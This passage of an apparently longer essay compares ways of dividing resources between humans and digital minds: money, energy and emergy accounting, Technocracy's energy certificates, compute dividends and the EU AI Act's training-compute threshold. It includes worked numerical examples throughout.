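Unlike joules and FLOP, prices reflect *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative that somebody gives up. Suppose a farmer can earn $700 a year by growing wheat on a hectare, or $2,000 by leasing it for solar panels. Growing the wheat means that other people give up electricity worth $2,000 a year to them, after the other costs of producing it. Counting the joules in the wheat would miss this, since the same number of joules might come from a field that nobody else wanted. Whether a share of resources seems fair depends partly on what everyone else gives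 up for it, and prices are the only unit so far that is meant to measure that.

Buyers and sellers also don't need to agree about what is valuable. A utilitarian and a believer in human rights can trade electricity at $325 a megawatt-day without settling whose welfare counts for more. This would help greatly in dividing electricity between people and digital minds, because nobody can measure a digital mind's welfare against a person's.

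Money also does well on two of the four tests for a unit. It already covers land, food, power, chips, software and patents, though it is hard to apply to things nobody sells, such as a wild river. Like the kilowatt, it also resists copying, because a digital mind that splits into ten has to divide its savings among the copies.

A price reflects opportunity cost only if buyers and sellers can't manipulate it. PJM checks for this risk by testing whether the grid could manage without its three most important suppliers. Its auction fails that test, so in the latest one PJM capped the price every existing power station could ask for. A market between humans and digital minds would need a similar supervisor, which might have to monitor traders who think much faster than it does.

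### An exchange rate that depends on the division

The main objection to money is that prices depend on who has it. A deliberately simple example shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose the world contains one unit of land and one unit of energy. Humans spend half of their money on each, and digital minds spend everything on energy. If humans hold a fraction *h* of all wealth, total spending on land is h/2. Total spending on energy is the humans' h/2 plus the digital minds' 1 − h, which comes to 1 − h/2. Because the supplies are equal, the price of energy measured in land is just the ratio of the two:

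(1 − h/2) / (h/2) = (2 − h) / h

| Human share of wealth | Price of energy in land | Land that humans get | Energy that humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | all | all |
| Half | 3 | all | 1/3 |
| One tenth | 19 | all | 1/19 |

In the last row, humans have all the land and one nineteenth of the energy. That is 10 per cent of the world's resources at the prices in that row, 29 per cent at the prices in the middle row, and 53 per cent at the prices in the top row. The same allocation would therefore satisfy a treaty promising humans at least a quarter of all resources at the top and middle rows' prices, but violate it at the last row's.

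PJM's customers have already met a mild version of the problem. The auction price of capacity rose more than ninefold between 2024/25 and 2025/26. Measured in dollars, a home that used the same amount of capacity in both years would appear to have received a larger share of resources, even though it got nothing extra.

The example's numbers are extreme because it assumes extreme tastes. Digital minds would want some land, if only for data centres and solar panels. If they spent a fifth of their money on it, the price of energy would be 1.9 when humans held half the wealth and 3.3 when they held a tenth, a large rise but far below the example's 19. If the two sides spent their money in the same proportions, the price wouldn't change as wealth shifted between them. Economists often accept this problem among people, whose budgets are fairly similar, but humans and digital minds have very different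 needs.

When firms can build more power stations, a rise in demand may push up the price of electricity for a while, but over time the price should settle near the cost of building more. This argument works well for energy in the long run but is much weaker for land. PJM's experience also suggests that the long run can take many years.

One could first divide money fairly and then use the prices that result. The obvious division gives each individual equal money. If there are *n* digital minds for every human, humans hold 1/(1 + n) of the wealth, and the formula gives an energy price of 2n + 1 units of land, which is 3 with one digital mind per person and 19 with nine. The fair exchange rate therefore depends on how many copies the digital minds have made. Fixing prices at some past date would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the date, and a price index would require a similar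 choice about whose basket of goods to use.

Ownership can matter more than prices. If humans owned all the land in the example and digital minds owned all the energy, humans could not buy any energy, because digital minds would have no use for the land. Humans would need something else to sell, which for most people is their labour.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Robin Hanson has long studied what happens to labour when software can do it. In the 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* and the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagines that engineers learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The emulation, which he calls an "em", thinks and works like the person it came from, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it.

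The model relies only on ordinary supply and demand. Suppose an em can earn $30 an hour and costs $20 an hour to run. Investors will make copies, put them to work and split the $10 surplus with them. The copies compete for the same jobs, so the wage falls until it reaches $20 and copying is no longer worthwhile. If better hardware cuts the running cost to $2, the wage falls to $2 too. This is the economist Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until wages reach subsistence.

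A digital mind's subsistence cost today depends on how much compute it needs. The reference digital mind needs about ten H100s even at their peak 16-bit speed, which would cost $20 to $30 an hour at 2025 rents. The American federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, so humans would be the cheaper workers. If a digital mind needs to match only the parts of the brain that serve cognition, at 10^14 FLOP/s, it would cost 20 to 30 cents an hour, and no human could live on a competing wage. Falling chip prices are lowering the first cost towards the second.

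Hanson doesn't conclude that humans would starve, because he expects the em economy to grow so fast, perhaps doubling every month or so, that a person who owned even a modest amount of land or shares could become rich. People without assets would depend on insurance or charity. This is a forecast rather than an ideal, and it assumes that governments mostly allow copying. Limits on copying, like those that Shulman and Bostrom think necessary, would keep wages above subsistence by restricting the number of workers.

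An em at subsistence spends nearly all its income on hardware and power, so it behaves much like the energy-only buyer in the worked example. As more ems appear, the human share of total income may shrink, and the prices of what ems buy may rise relative to the prices of things only humans want. A division of resources measured in money at the start would then change without anyone voting to change it.

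### Markets among AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, a September 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is about a nearer prospect, AI agents that buy, sell and negotiate for people. They call such a system a "sandbox economy" and classify it by whether someone designed it or it emerged on its own, and by how *permeable* it is, meaning how easily money and shocks pass between it and the human economy. They think current trends lead to a large and very permeable agent economy that nobody planned. The risks they discuss include sudden crashes, like the May 2010 fall in American share prices that fast automated trading helped cause, and wider inequality, because people with more capable agents could get better deals.

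As one way to make allocation fairer, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agent an equal amount of a special currency to bid for scarce resources. The proposal draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's goods by auction. Everyone starts with the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction ends when nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. Equal endowments would prevent the rich from outbidding everyone else, at least while people can't buy the currency with ordinary money, but they would not remove differences in negotiating skill.

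The shares in this scheme belong to the human users, whom the agents only represent. If the agents were digital minds with their own claims, someone would have to decide whether each copy got its own clamshells, and the exchange rate would again depend on the number of copies.

A separate currency for agents' compute would also separate only the accounts, because their chips would still draw power from the same grid as people's homes. PJM's market monitor goes further, proposing that new data centres either bring their own generation or have it bought separately under fifteen-year contracts. Even then, they would compete with everyone else for gas turbines. Lahvis and colleagues report that building a gas-fired plant in the region cost about $1,100 per kilowatt on a 2022 estimate, and that recent estimates run as high as $3,000.

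## Feeding a person and running a model: comparing minds by energy used

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) measures what AI systems consume in joules rather than dollars, partly because the price of a kilowatt-hour changes with demand while the energy in it stays the same. Companies that sell access to models can also change their prices, and prices do not always reflect large differences in energy use. On the same set of professional tasks, the model GPT-OSS 120B used 68 per cent less energy than GLM 5.2, although the two cost almost the same to run and took about as long.

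Energy also allows a direct comparison between people and machines. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made one in public on 20 February 2026.

### Altman's comparison

At an Indian Express event in New Delhi, held alongside the India AI Impact Summit, the interviewer asked Altman whether a single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as one and a half iPhone charges (The Indian Express, 2026). Altman said it was nothing close to that. He complained that people compare the energy it takes to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, when training a person takes energy too: "It takes like 20 years of life and all of the food you eat". He also mentioned the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He argued that the fair comparison starts after training on both sides, and that by this measure "probably, AI has already caught up on an energy efficiency basis".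 He accepted that AI's total energy use was a reasonable concern.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reported criticism of the comparison from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. The blog post One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) objected that training humans is "rather the point of our existence". On this view, Altman treats a person's life as only a means of producing answers. Other critics checked his arithmetic.

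### Twenty years of food against a training run

A person who uses 100 watts needs about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of food energy over twenty years. Critics on social media reached nearly the same figure and compared it with an estimated 50,000 MWh for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. If that estimate is right, the training run used as much energy as about 3,000 people get from food in their first twenty years.

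If we count a person's 2.5-kilowatt share of the world's primary energy instead of food alone, twenty years of life takes about 430 MWh. Training GPT-4 took about 115 times as much. Smaller models took far less. Training BLOOM, an open language model slightly larger than GPT-3, took 433 MWh, about the same as one person's first twenty years.

A model is trained once, so the training energy per answer depends on how many answers the model gives. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, which is 4.3 watt-hours (Wh) per answer over 300 million answers and 0.43 Wh over 3 billion. If GPT-4 had answered a billion queries a day for a year, its training would have added about 0.14 Wh to each.

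The 17.5 MWh used in raising a person adds about 220 Wh to each hour of work if it is spread over forty years of 2,000 working hours each. This is on top of the 100 Wh of food that the person uses in that hour. The energy used to train a model can be spread over the work of all its copies, but an educated adult can't be copied, so the energy used in an upbringing supports only one person's work.

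This matters for digital minds as well as for tools. Suppose that creating a digital mind took 50,000 MWh. Each copy's share would equal the energy the reference digital mind uses in 57 years if only ten copies ever ran, or in five hours if a million did.

Altman's point about evolution favors neither humans nor models. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so any energy spent on producing humanity also went into producing the models.

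### A page written by a person and by a machine

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) compares greenhouse-gas emissions rather than energy. It assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, roughly Mark Twain's pace, so a 250-word page takes fifty minutes. It then counts fifty minutes of the average person's emissions in the writer's country as the emissions from writing the page. That is about 1,400 grams for an American, at 15 tonnes a year, and about 180 grams for an Indian, at 1.9 tonnes.

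The estimate for ChatGPT combines an informal online figure of 0.38 grams of emissions per query with a share of the emissions from training. It assumes that OpenAI retrained the model every month, emitting 552 tonnes each time, and that users sent 300 million queries a month. Training then accounts for 1.84 grams per query, and the total is 2.2 grams. The same method gave 1.6 grams for BLOOM.

"The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans" concludes that a person emits 130 to 1,500 times as much carbon dioxide equivalent as AI per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times as much per illustration. The paper's rounded figures imply a smaller gap for writing, about 80 to 880 times, if one query produces one page.

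The human's emissions account for nearly all of the gap. By the same rule, an American who spends a minute typing the prompt and a few seconds waiting for the answer emits about 30 grams, roughly fifteen times as much as the model.

The study caused controversy before it was published. VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans?* described a debate among AI researchers about how hard it is to account for the ways climate, society and technology affect one another. Tomlinson told his university, UC Irvine (2023), that AI is "a train wreck" compared with a word processor, but that people should compare it with a human collaborator because it does that job. Later in 2024, Ren and Tomlinson examined the conflict between the alarming and the reassuring accounts in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*.

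### Where the account stops

Altman has put the energy of an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Google reports a median of 0.24 Wh for its Gemini models, and Microsoft researchers estimate a median of 0.31. How long a person can think before using 0.34 Wh depends on how much of their energy use one counts:

| Energy counted for the person | Power | Time to use 0.34 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 20 W | 61 seconds |
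| Food | 100 W | 12 seconds |
| Office building | 910 W | 1.3 seconds |
| Average share of world primary energy | 2,500 W | 0.5 seconds |

The office figure comes from *MADP* (2026), a study of automated invoice processing, which assumes that each worker has ten square metres of office using 160 kilowatt-hours per square metre a year. That averages 910 watts over 220 eight-hour days. *MADP* also estimates emissions from commuting, heating, cooling and equipment at 3.5 kilograms per worker per day. This is about 0.44 kilograms an hour, a quarter of the rate that Tomlinson and colleagues attribute to an American writer.

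A person who answers an easy question from memory in five seconds uses less energy than the model in the first two rows of the table and more in the last two. A person who needs ten minutes uses more than the model in every row. So Altman is probably right about questions that a model can answer briefly and a person can't.

The comparison also has to limit what counts toward the machine's energy use. Tomlinson and colleagues leave out the engineers who built the AI, just as they leave out the writer's parents. They checked the energy used to make the chips and found it negligible compared with the energy used to train and run the AI.

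### What counts as one answer

A query can be a request for a synonym or for a week's worth of programming. Popular Science's *Certain AI prompts generate 50x more CO₂ than others* attributes much of the difference in emissions to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled AI use at Australian universities and found that the most demanding 10 per cent of requests use about 60 per cent of the electricity. They estimate that multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of prompts users type understates electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 today, and of about 15 in a scenario for 2030 in which universities rely heavily on AI agents. This is because the median request uses far less electricity than the mean, and a single prompt can set off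 many further calls to the model.

The central estimate of the energy used to run AI models for a university of 20,000 students is 17.3 MWh a year, almost the same as the energy in one person's food over twenty years. The range is wide, from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh, partly because AI companies don't disclose the size of their models. The estimate excludes the energy used for training.

Zeinali and colleagues instead ran models on 220 whole tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning a factory schedule. Another AI model judged whether each result was at least as good as a human expert's. This judge agreed with human reviewers in only 23 of 32 cases, so the success rates are rough estimates.

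GLM 5.2 used about 119 Wh per task, 350 times Altman's figure for an average query. It saved an average of 1.64 hours of expert time per task, counting failed attempts as saving nothing. An expert uses about 164 Wh of food energy in that time, so the two are similar if we count only food for the person.

Counting only food, the result reverses if the expert also uses AI. GLM 5.2 then matches the expert's work about half as often, and the time it saves falls by 65 per cent, to a little under 35 minutes. The expert's food for that time comes to 57 Wh, less than half of what the machine uses, though the expert's own AI would add to the human total. At 2.5 kilowatts, the person still uses about twelve times as much energy as the machine.

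The iPhone question seems more reasonable given this. One and a half charges use roughly 20 Wh, about sixty times as much energy as an average query but only a sixth as much as one of these tasks.

### Whether living is a cost of the work

If an American writer hands a page to an AI, the writer still eats, heats a house and drives a car, so most of the 1,400 grams would be emitted anyway. The switch might save only the emissions from the writer's computer, which are 27 grams over fifty minutes for a laptop and 72 for a desktop. That is still at least twelve times what the AI emits, but it is saved only if the computer is turned off. If the writer uses the free time to write another page, the AI's two grams are extra emissions. Tomlinson and colleagues warn that freed time may have new environmental impacts.

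Attributing all the emissions of a person's life to their work also risks counting the same emissions many times. A comparison of foods attributes a loaf's emissions to the loaf. Attributing them again to a page written by the person who ate it, and then to whatever the page's readers produced, would count them three times.

The wider account is defensible for some purposes. A government that wanted to know how many workers a fixed energy supply could support would have to include the energy used for their homes and food. But their written output would be irrelevant to that question.

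If a digital mind's interests count, the same reasoning applies to the electricity that keeps it running. It would be a double standard to count that electricity toward the energy used for its output but not count a human's food. An employer can use energy per page to see which worker is cheaper, but a fair division of resources depends more on how much energy each side needs to live.

### One human month, ten digital years

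Shulman and Bostrom make that second comparison in their example, where the energy one human uses in a month runs ten digital minds for a year. Each mind therefore uses 1/120 of a human's power.

If the human uses 2.5 kilowatts, that is about 21 watts. To run the reference digital mind on so little, the hardware must perform

10^16 / 20.6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule

This is about 490 times the 10^12 that Sharma uses for 2026 hardware. If the human's share is only 100 watts of food, each mind gets 0.83 watts, and the hardware must be about 12,000 times as efficient as it is now.

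The compute that a digital mind needs matters even more than how one counts the human's energy:

| Compute needed per mind (FLOP/s) | Improvement needed, all primary energy | Improvement needed, food only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10^12 (small language model) | none | 1.7 times |
| 10^14 (parts of the brain that serve cognition) | 4.9 times | 120 times |
| 10^15 | 49 times | 1,200 times |
| 10^16 (reference digital mind) | 490 times | 12,000 times |
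| 10^17 | 4,900 times | 120,000 times |

On the smallest benchmark, a human's 2.5 kilowatts could already sustain far more than 120 digital minds. On the largest, even hardware as energy-efficient as the human brain would not be efficient enough. A brain that performs 10^17 FLOP/s on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, while the food-only account would require 1.2 × 10^17.

For the reference digital mind, the 490-fold improvement would make chips almost exactly as energy-efficient as a human brain that does 10^16 FLOP/s. A 12,000-fold improvement would make them about 24 times as efficient as that brain.

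If the digital minds' electricity came from power stations that lost half their fuel's energy as heat, the 490-fold figure would double to about 980. Anyone writing a rule to ration energy between humans and digital minds would have to decide whether to measure fuel or electricity, and whether the human ration covered a home or only meals.

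## Energy certificates and compute dividends: entitlements paid in physical units

In the 1930s an American movement called Technocracy drew up a plan to ration energy across North America. Its leader, the engineer Howard Scott, and his followers believed that machines had made the continent too productive for money to distribute its output. They wanted to pay every adult the same income in units of energy, and to charge for each good the energy it took to make. The movement's textbook, Technocracy, Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* (1934), has no named author, but people credit much of it to the geologist M. King Hubbert, later known for forecasting the peak of American oil production.

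The technocrats wrote during the Depression, when factories stood idle while people went without the goods those factories could make, and they blamed money. Suppose a government planned $200 billion worth of goods for the year and handed out $200 billion to buy them. Prices might change, so that the money no longer covered the goods. People might save some of it, leaving goods unsold and causing factories to cut back. And because money can change hands, some people would acquire other people's until a few could buy control of the whole system.

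### An income of 100,000 kilocalories a day

Prices in energy units were supposed to stay stable, because the energy needed to make a good changes only when the production method changes. A factory would divide the energy it used over some period by the number of items it made. If a bakery used 500 kilowatt-hours to bake 1,000 loaves, it would add half a kilowatt-hour to the energy already used for each loaf's flour and transport. The technocrats' own example was a Ford car, which used about a gallon of petrol to go 15 miles.

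Planners would decide how much energy the continent could use over the next two years. They would first deduct the energy needed for new factories, roads, houses, hospitals and schools, and for caring for children. Adults over 25, men and women alike, would divide the rest equally and keep their income after they stopped work at about 45. The *Technocracy Study Course* illustrates this with an income of 100,000 kilocalories a day. That is about 4.8 kilowatts, or fifty times the energy in a person's food, and driving the Ford 15 miles would use nearly a third of it.

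Nobody could lend, sell or save this income. Only the person named on a certificate could use it, a rule meant to end theft, bribery and great fortunes. Certificates would lapse after two years. The technocrats chose that period because the continent's full industrial cycle, including the growing season of Cuban sugar cane, took a little over one year. If people could save, they might all spend at once later, and factories would swing between idleness and overload. Unspent income would reduce production. If the continent had planned to burn 4 billion tons of coal but needed only 3 billion, the rest would stay in the ground.

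Fezer (1938) described the paperwork in *The Energy Certificate*, a pamphlet for the movement. His specimen shows a blast-furnace worker with 13,090 units left, spending 23 of them on a pair of men's shoes, size 11, width E, at 9:05 p.m. Planners would collect such records every day and use them to decide what to make. Certificates could buy only things for personal use, so people would be charged for car journeys by time and distance but could not own a car or part of a factory.

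No government adopted the plan, but its basic idea was older than the movement and outlived it. Martinez-Alier's *Energy-Related Issues in Early Economic Literature* begins with Podolinsky's nineteenth-century studies of energy in farming. Berndt's *From technocracy to net energy analysis* (1982) follows the recurring theory that energy determines value from the 1930s to the energy accounting of his own time.

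### Odum's solar joules

The technocrats counted the fuel that people burn but not the sunlight that grew the wheat, and Fezer left out the workers' own energy because it came to less than 2 per cent of the total. The ecologist Howard Odum wanted to count everything. *Emergy*, spelled with an m, is the available energy of one kind, usually sunlight, that nature and people have used up, directly and indirectly, to make something. Its unit is the solar emjoule (sej).

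Each product has a *transformity*, the number of solar emjoules used to make one joule of it. If 100,000 joules of sunlight produce 100 joules of grass, and cattle turn the grass into 10 joules of beef, then grass has a transformity of 1,000 and beef 10,000. Odum thought it invalid to treat a joule of grass as equal to a joule of beef.

Odum (1998), in *Emergy Evaluation*, worked through a case from a Florida lawsuit, in which a landowner had destroyed 84 hectares of mangroves. One of the swamp's inputs was fresh water from inland, 1.3 cubic metres a year for each square metre. Fresh water can do work as it mixes with salt water, about 5 joules per gram, so the energy input was

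1.3 m³/m² × 10^6 g/m³ × 5 J/g × 840,000 m² ≈ 5.5 × 10^12 J a year

Odum multiplied the water's energy by its transformity, 4.9 × 10^4 sej per joule, to get 2.7 × 10^17 sej. To convert that into money, he divided the emergy the American economy used in a year by its gross product, which gave 1.3 × 10^12 sej per dollar. The water was therefore worth about $207,000 a year. Tides and rain brought the total to $320,000, and Odum multiplied that by eight to include the economic activity such an environment normally attracts. The fish and wood had a market value in the thousands of dollars. The landowner settled out of court.

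In *Emergy and environmental policy making*, Ulgiati, Ghisellini and colleagues (2026) recommend emergy as a policy "currency" based on nature instead of the market. They report an estimate that a joule of electricity embodies 5.69 × 10^5 solar emjoules (sej) if it comes from an oil-fired power station and 1.45 × 10^5 sej if it comes from solar panels, so the same emergy ration would run a digital mind for almost four times as long on solar power.

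The method can also compare the reference digital mind with a person. Odum's total for the United States comes to about 3.3 × 10^16 sej a year per American in the late 1990s, or roughly 5 × 10^16 using later researchers' higher estimate of the energy driving the biosphere. The reference digital mind, at 10 kilowatts, would use 4.6 × 10^16 sej a year on solar power, about the same as the American, and 1.8 × 10^17 on oil. The digital mind's figures leave out the emergy of making its chips and training it.

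But emergy measures how much energy went into making a thing, which can be a bad guide to what it is worth. Odum accepted that a badly run process may give its product a higher transformity than necessary, so a loaf from a wasteful bakery would have a higher emergy value than an identical loaf from an efficient one. The unit isn't very stable either. Researchers have put the yearly emergy of the biosphere at 9.44, then 15.83, then 12.0 × 10^24 solar emjoules (sej), and each revision rescaled the transformities that depend on it.

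### Does energy measure value?

In *Energy Analysis and Economic Valuation*, Georgescu-Roegen (1979) attacked what he called the "energetic" dogma, the view that only energy matters, which the energy crisis of the 1970s had revived. He argued that matter is important too. The technocrats had already faced this problem. They wanted to minimise the energy used for housing, but they ruled out fashionable metal houses because the chromium was needed for alloy steel, a constraint that could not be found by counting energy alone.

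One reply is that matter can be valued in energy, since with enough energy people could recover scattered atoms from anywhere. It can, but the amount needed depends so heavily on the method that the theoretical minimum is almost useless. Separating a kilogram of copper from seawater that contains one part per billion takes a little under a megajoule at the thermodynamic minimum. But it would also require handling a billion kilograms of water, and merely lifting that water by one metre takes about 10,000 megajoules.

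Georgescu-Roegen also denied that energy could explain value. He pointed out elsewhere that useful things generally need low-entropy matter and energy, but that poisonous mushrooms do too. This objection seems right, and it also applies to emergy. It is a weaker objection to a resource measure, which only has to show how much each side received.

In *Engineers and Planners*, the economist Friedrich Hayek blamed the popularity of economic planning on people applying engineers' ideal of conscious control to society as a whole. His best-known argument against planning, from a 1945 essay on the use of knowledge, is that prices let people adjust to scarcity without knowing its cause. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise, whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

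Under energy certificates, the price of a good may not rise when it becomes scarce. If a tin mine closes, producing tin at the remaining mines may take as much energy as before, so people keep buying the same amount until there is none left. Planners would see stocks falling from their records of every purchase, but they wouldn't know which users could most easily do without tin. They could raise its price above the energy used to produce it, but then the certificates would no longer measure energy. Computing has the same problem, since an hour on a scarce new processor and an hour on an obsolete one may use the same number of joules.

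The technocrats claimed that scarcity was over. Fezer wrote that the certificate did not apply to any society "operating under scarcity conditions". The technocrats argued that a person can consume only so much, because a day has 24 hours and people sleep for a third of them, so an equal income could be larger than most people would care to spend. This argument is reasonable for people in a rich economy, but a digital mind doesn't have to sleep, could use twice the power to think twice as fast, and could copy itself, so its demand for energy has no obvious ceiling.

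### What free energy fixes

The plainest objection is that joules of bread, heat and electricity are not interchangeable. Part of the answer is to count free energy, the part that can do work. Electricity is almost entirely free energy. Heat is not, and the share of it that can be turned into work depends on the temperature T of the source and the temperature T₀ of the surroundings, both in kelvin:

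1 − T₀/T

For water at 60°C in a room at 20°C, this is 1 − 293/333, or 12 per cent. The reference digital mind might warm such water with its 10 kilowatts of waste heat. Measured in joules, it would give back everything it took. Measured in free energy, it would give back 1.2 kilowatts, which is also the least power an ideal heat pump would need to supply the same warmth. (The technocrats were keen on heat pumps, and proposed to warm houses with what amounted to refrigerators run in reverse.)

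The technocrats and Odum both came close to this measure. The *Technocracy Study Course* defines physical cost as energy "degraded" in production, and Odum started from energy available to do work. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who add up raw joules.

Food is harder to compare with electricity. Nearly all the chemical energy in bread is free energy, so a joule of bread and a joule of electricity count as equal, yet a person can't eat electricity. A power station could burn bread and recover perhaps a third of its energy as electricity, while growing wheat under electric lamps returns roughly 1 to 3 per cent of the electricity as food. At that rate, feeding one person would take between 3 and 10 kilowatts, and the upper figure is as much as the reference digital mind uses.

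*Energy and Economic Theory* explains why markets treat some forms of energy as different goods. When one form converts into another with little loss, their prices stay close together, as the prices of iron in different shapes do. When the losses are large, industry converts in one direction only, and buyers treat the two forms as separate commodities, as they usually do with bread and electricity.

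Free energy also leaves out land, scarce materials and the time when somebody needs the power. The temperature of the surroundings changes what a joule can do over cosmic time, but this hardly matters within one city and one year. A free-energy ration would be a decent way to divide electricity and fuel, but a poor way to divide all resources.

### Universal basic compute

Interest in such schemes has returned because AI might reduce what people can earn by working. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported that Altman thinks nobody knows what to do about it. Altman used to favour cash payments, and had backed a basic income trial that, according to TechSpot, paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month.

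In May 2024, on the All-In podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a share of the computing capacity behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research, as Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reported. In July 2025, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, he described a similar idea in which everyone would share part of the world's yearly output of AI tokens.

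By 2026 Altman was vaguer. He told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in basic income as much as he once had, according to AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*, a repost of an April news story. He now wanted some form of collective ownership, "in compute or in equities or something else". Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that such private schemes would make people dependent on companies, and argues that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes.

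These remarks leave open how large a slice would be, who would pay for the chips, and what a holder would own once GPT-8 had replaced GPT-7. No government or company is known to pay a universal compute dividend.

The closest working arrangements are much narrower. Chatbot companies let people use their models free up to a limit, but users can't sell any unused allowance. The US National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives researchers credits that they exchange for time on particular supercomputers at published rates. These credits look rather like energy certificates, since they go to approved users, expire, and buy only one kind of thing.

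### Energy or compute as money

Some technology executives go further and expect energy or compute to become money. Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that compute would be "the currency of the future". Elon Musk told the investor Nikhil Kamath in late 2025 that energy was the true currency and that money would matter much less once AI and robots could meet everyone's needs.

Taken literally, the claims have a practical problem. People use money to save, as well as to buy things and quote prices, but electricity and processor time are flows, so neither works well for saving. A promise of future electricity or compute would last longer, but its value would depend on whether the issuer could be trusted to deliver. Bitcoin, which Musk gave as an example of money based on energy, doesn't solve this. Its network uses a lot of electricity to issue coins, but nobody has to give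 holders any electricity in return.

Either energy or compute could still serve as a unit for quoting prices. Altman has also suggested that companies will sell AI on a meter, like electricity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter*. A meter needs a unit of service, but customers can still pay in dollars, as they do for kilowatt-hours. The technocrats would have rejected the word "currency" because they designed certificates that could not circulate.

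### Equal certificates for the reference pair

Suppose the human and the reference digital mind each receive the technocrats' 100,000 kilocalories a day, or an average of 4.8 kilowatts. The human uses 2.5 kilowatts and has 2.3 to spare. The digital mind needs 10 kilowatts, so it can run for 11.6 hours a day. If its electricity comes from a power station that loses half its fuel's energy as heat, its certificates would have to cover all the fuel, and it could run for less than six hours.

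The human can't help the digital mind, because the technocrats' certificates are not transferable. If they were, the spare 2.3 kilowatts would let the digital mind run for about 17 hours a day on the electricity-only account. Instead, almost half of the human's ration would go unused while the digital mind was short of energy. A ban on gifts and sales does little harm when everyone has more than enough.

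The result depends on 2026 hardware. Chips about twice as efficient as Sharma's central estimate would close the gap. At the top of Sharma's range, the digital mind would need only 1 kilowatt and would have more to spare than the human.

The technocrats would have paid for houses and hospitals out of the common fund before distributing any income, so the human's own spending would be lower than 2.5 kilowatts. If the fund pays for a person's house, a digital mind could reasonably ask it to pay for the data centre and its cooling.

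Copying would also be a problem, because each new copy of a digital mind could claim a share. Fezer's certificates carry a registration number that each person receives at birth, and before the age of 25 people get a maintenance allowance instead of a full share. This rule would delay the reward for copying, but a digital mind might argue that a copy of a thirty-year-old mind should count as thirty and get a full share immediately.

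### A compute dividend for the reference pair

In January 2026 Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, said that AI might need more than 10 yottaflops, or 10^25 FLOP/s, within five years, Tech Newsday reported. On 2026 hardware that would take about 10^13 watts, half the world's primary energy use, so Su was presumably assuming better chips or less precise arithmetic. Ten yottaflops would be enough to run a billion reference digital minds.

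If those billion minds and 8.1 billion people shared the world's AI compute equally, each would get about 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A digital mind could run on its own share for only 2.6 hours a day, so it would need to rent the shares of about eight people to run all day. People would hold 89 per cent of the compute, but it would not directly meet their need for food.

A slice of that size is roughly one H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed. At 2025 rents of two to three dollars an hour, the human would earn $17,500 to $26,000 a year by renting it out, enough to live on in most countries. But the digital mind would have to earn $16 to $24 an hour to rent eight H100s. If it could not find work at that wage, the human would have no one to rent to. Compute rents could also fall while food prices did not, as happened between 2023 and 2025. Cash would not lose value in this way. In the trial that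 Altman backed, people who received $1,000 a month increased their spending most on food, rent and transport.

Altman's version allows resale, which is essential for humans but brings back the danger that the technocrats wanted to remove. When Russia privatised its state companies in the early 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher, and many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash at once. A compute dividend could let people rent out their share by the day but forbid them to sell it permanently. They would keep their share, but how much food they could buy would still depend on the price of compute.

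## Fixed amounts or moving shares: computing thresholds in law and fishing quotas

If a government promised digital minds a fixed ration in watts or FLOP/s, the ration would support more thought every year as chips and algorithms improved. Lawmakers have already written physical quantities into rules and had conditions change afterward. The European Union did this with a threshold for AI training, and New Zealand did it with rights to catch fish.

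### Why 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under *Article 51* of the Act, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The reference digital mind would need about 32 years to do that many operations.

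Regulators care about what a model can do, but compute is easier to check. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that officials can count compute, that large training runs are hard to hide, and that governments can withhold chips because few firms make them. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that models trained with more compute also tend to score better on tests.

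The threshold dates from 2023, when it lay just below the computation used to train a handful of leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra 5.0 × 10^25.

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and another 22 that might have been. That list ends in mid-2025, so the current count must be higher. The largest model on it, xAI's Grok-3, was trained with 46 times that amount. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

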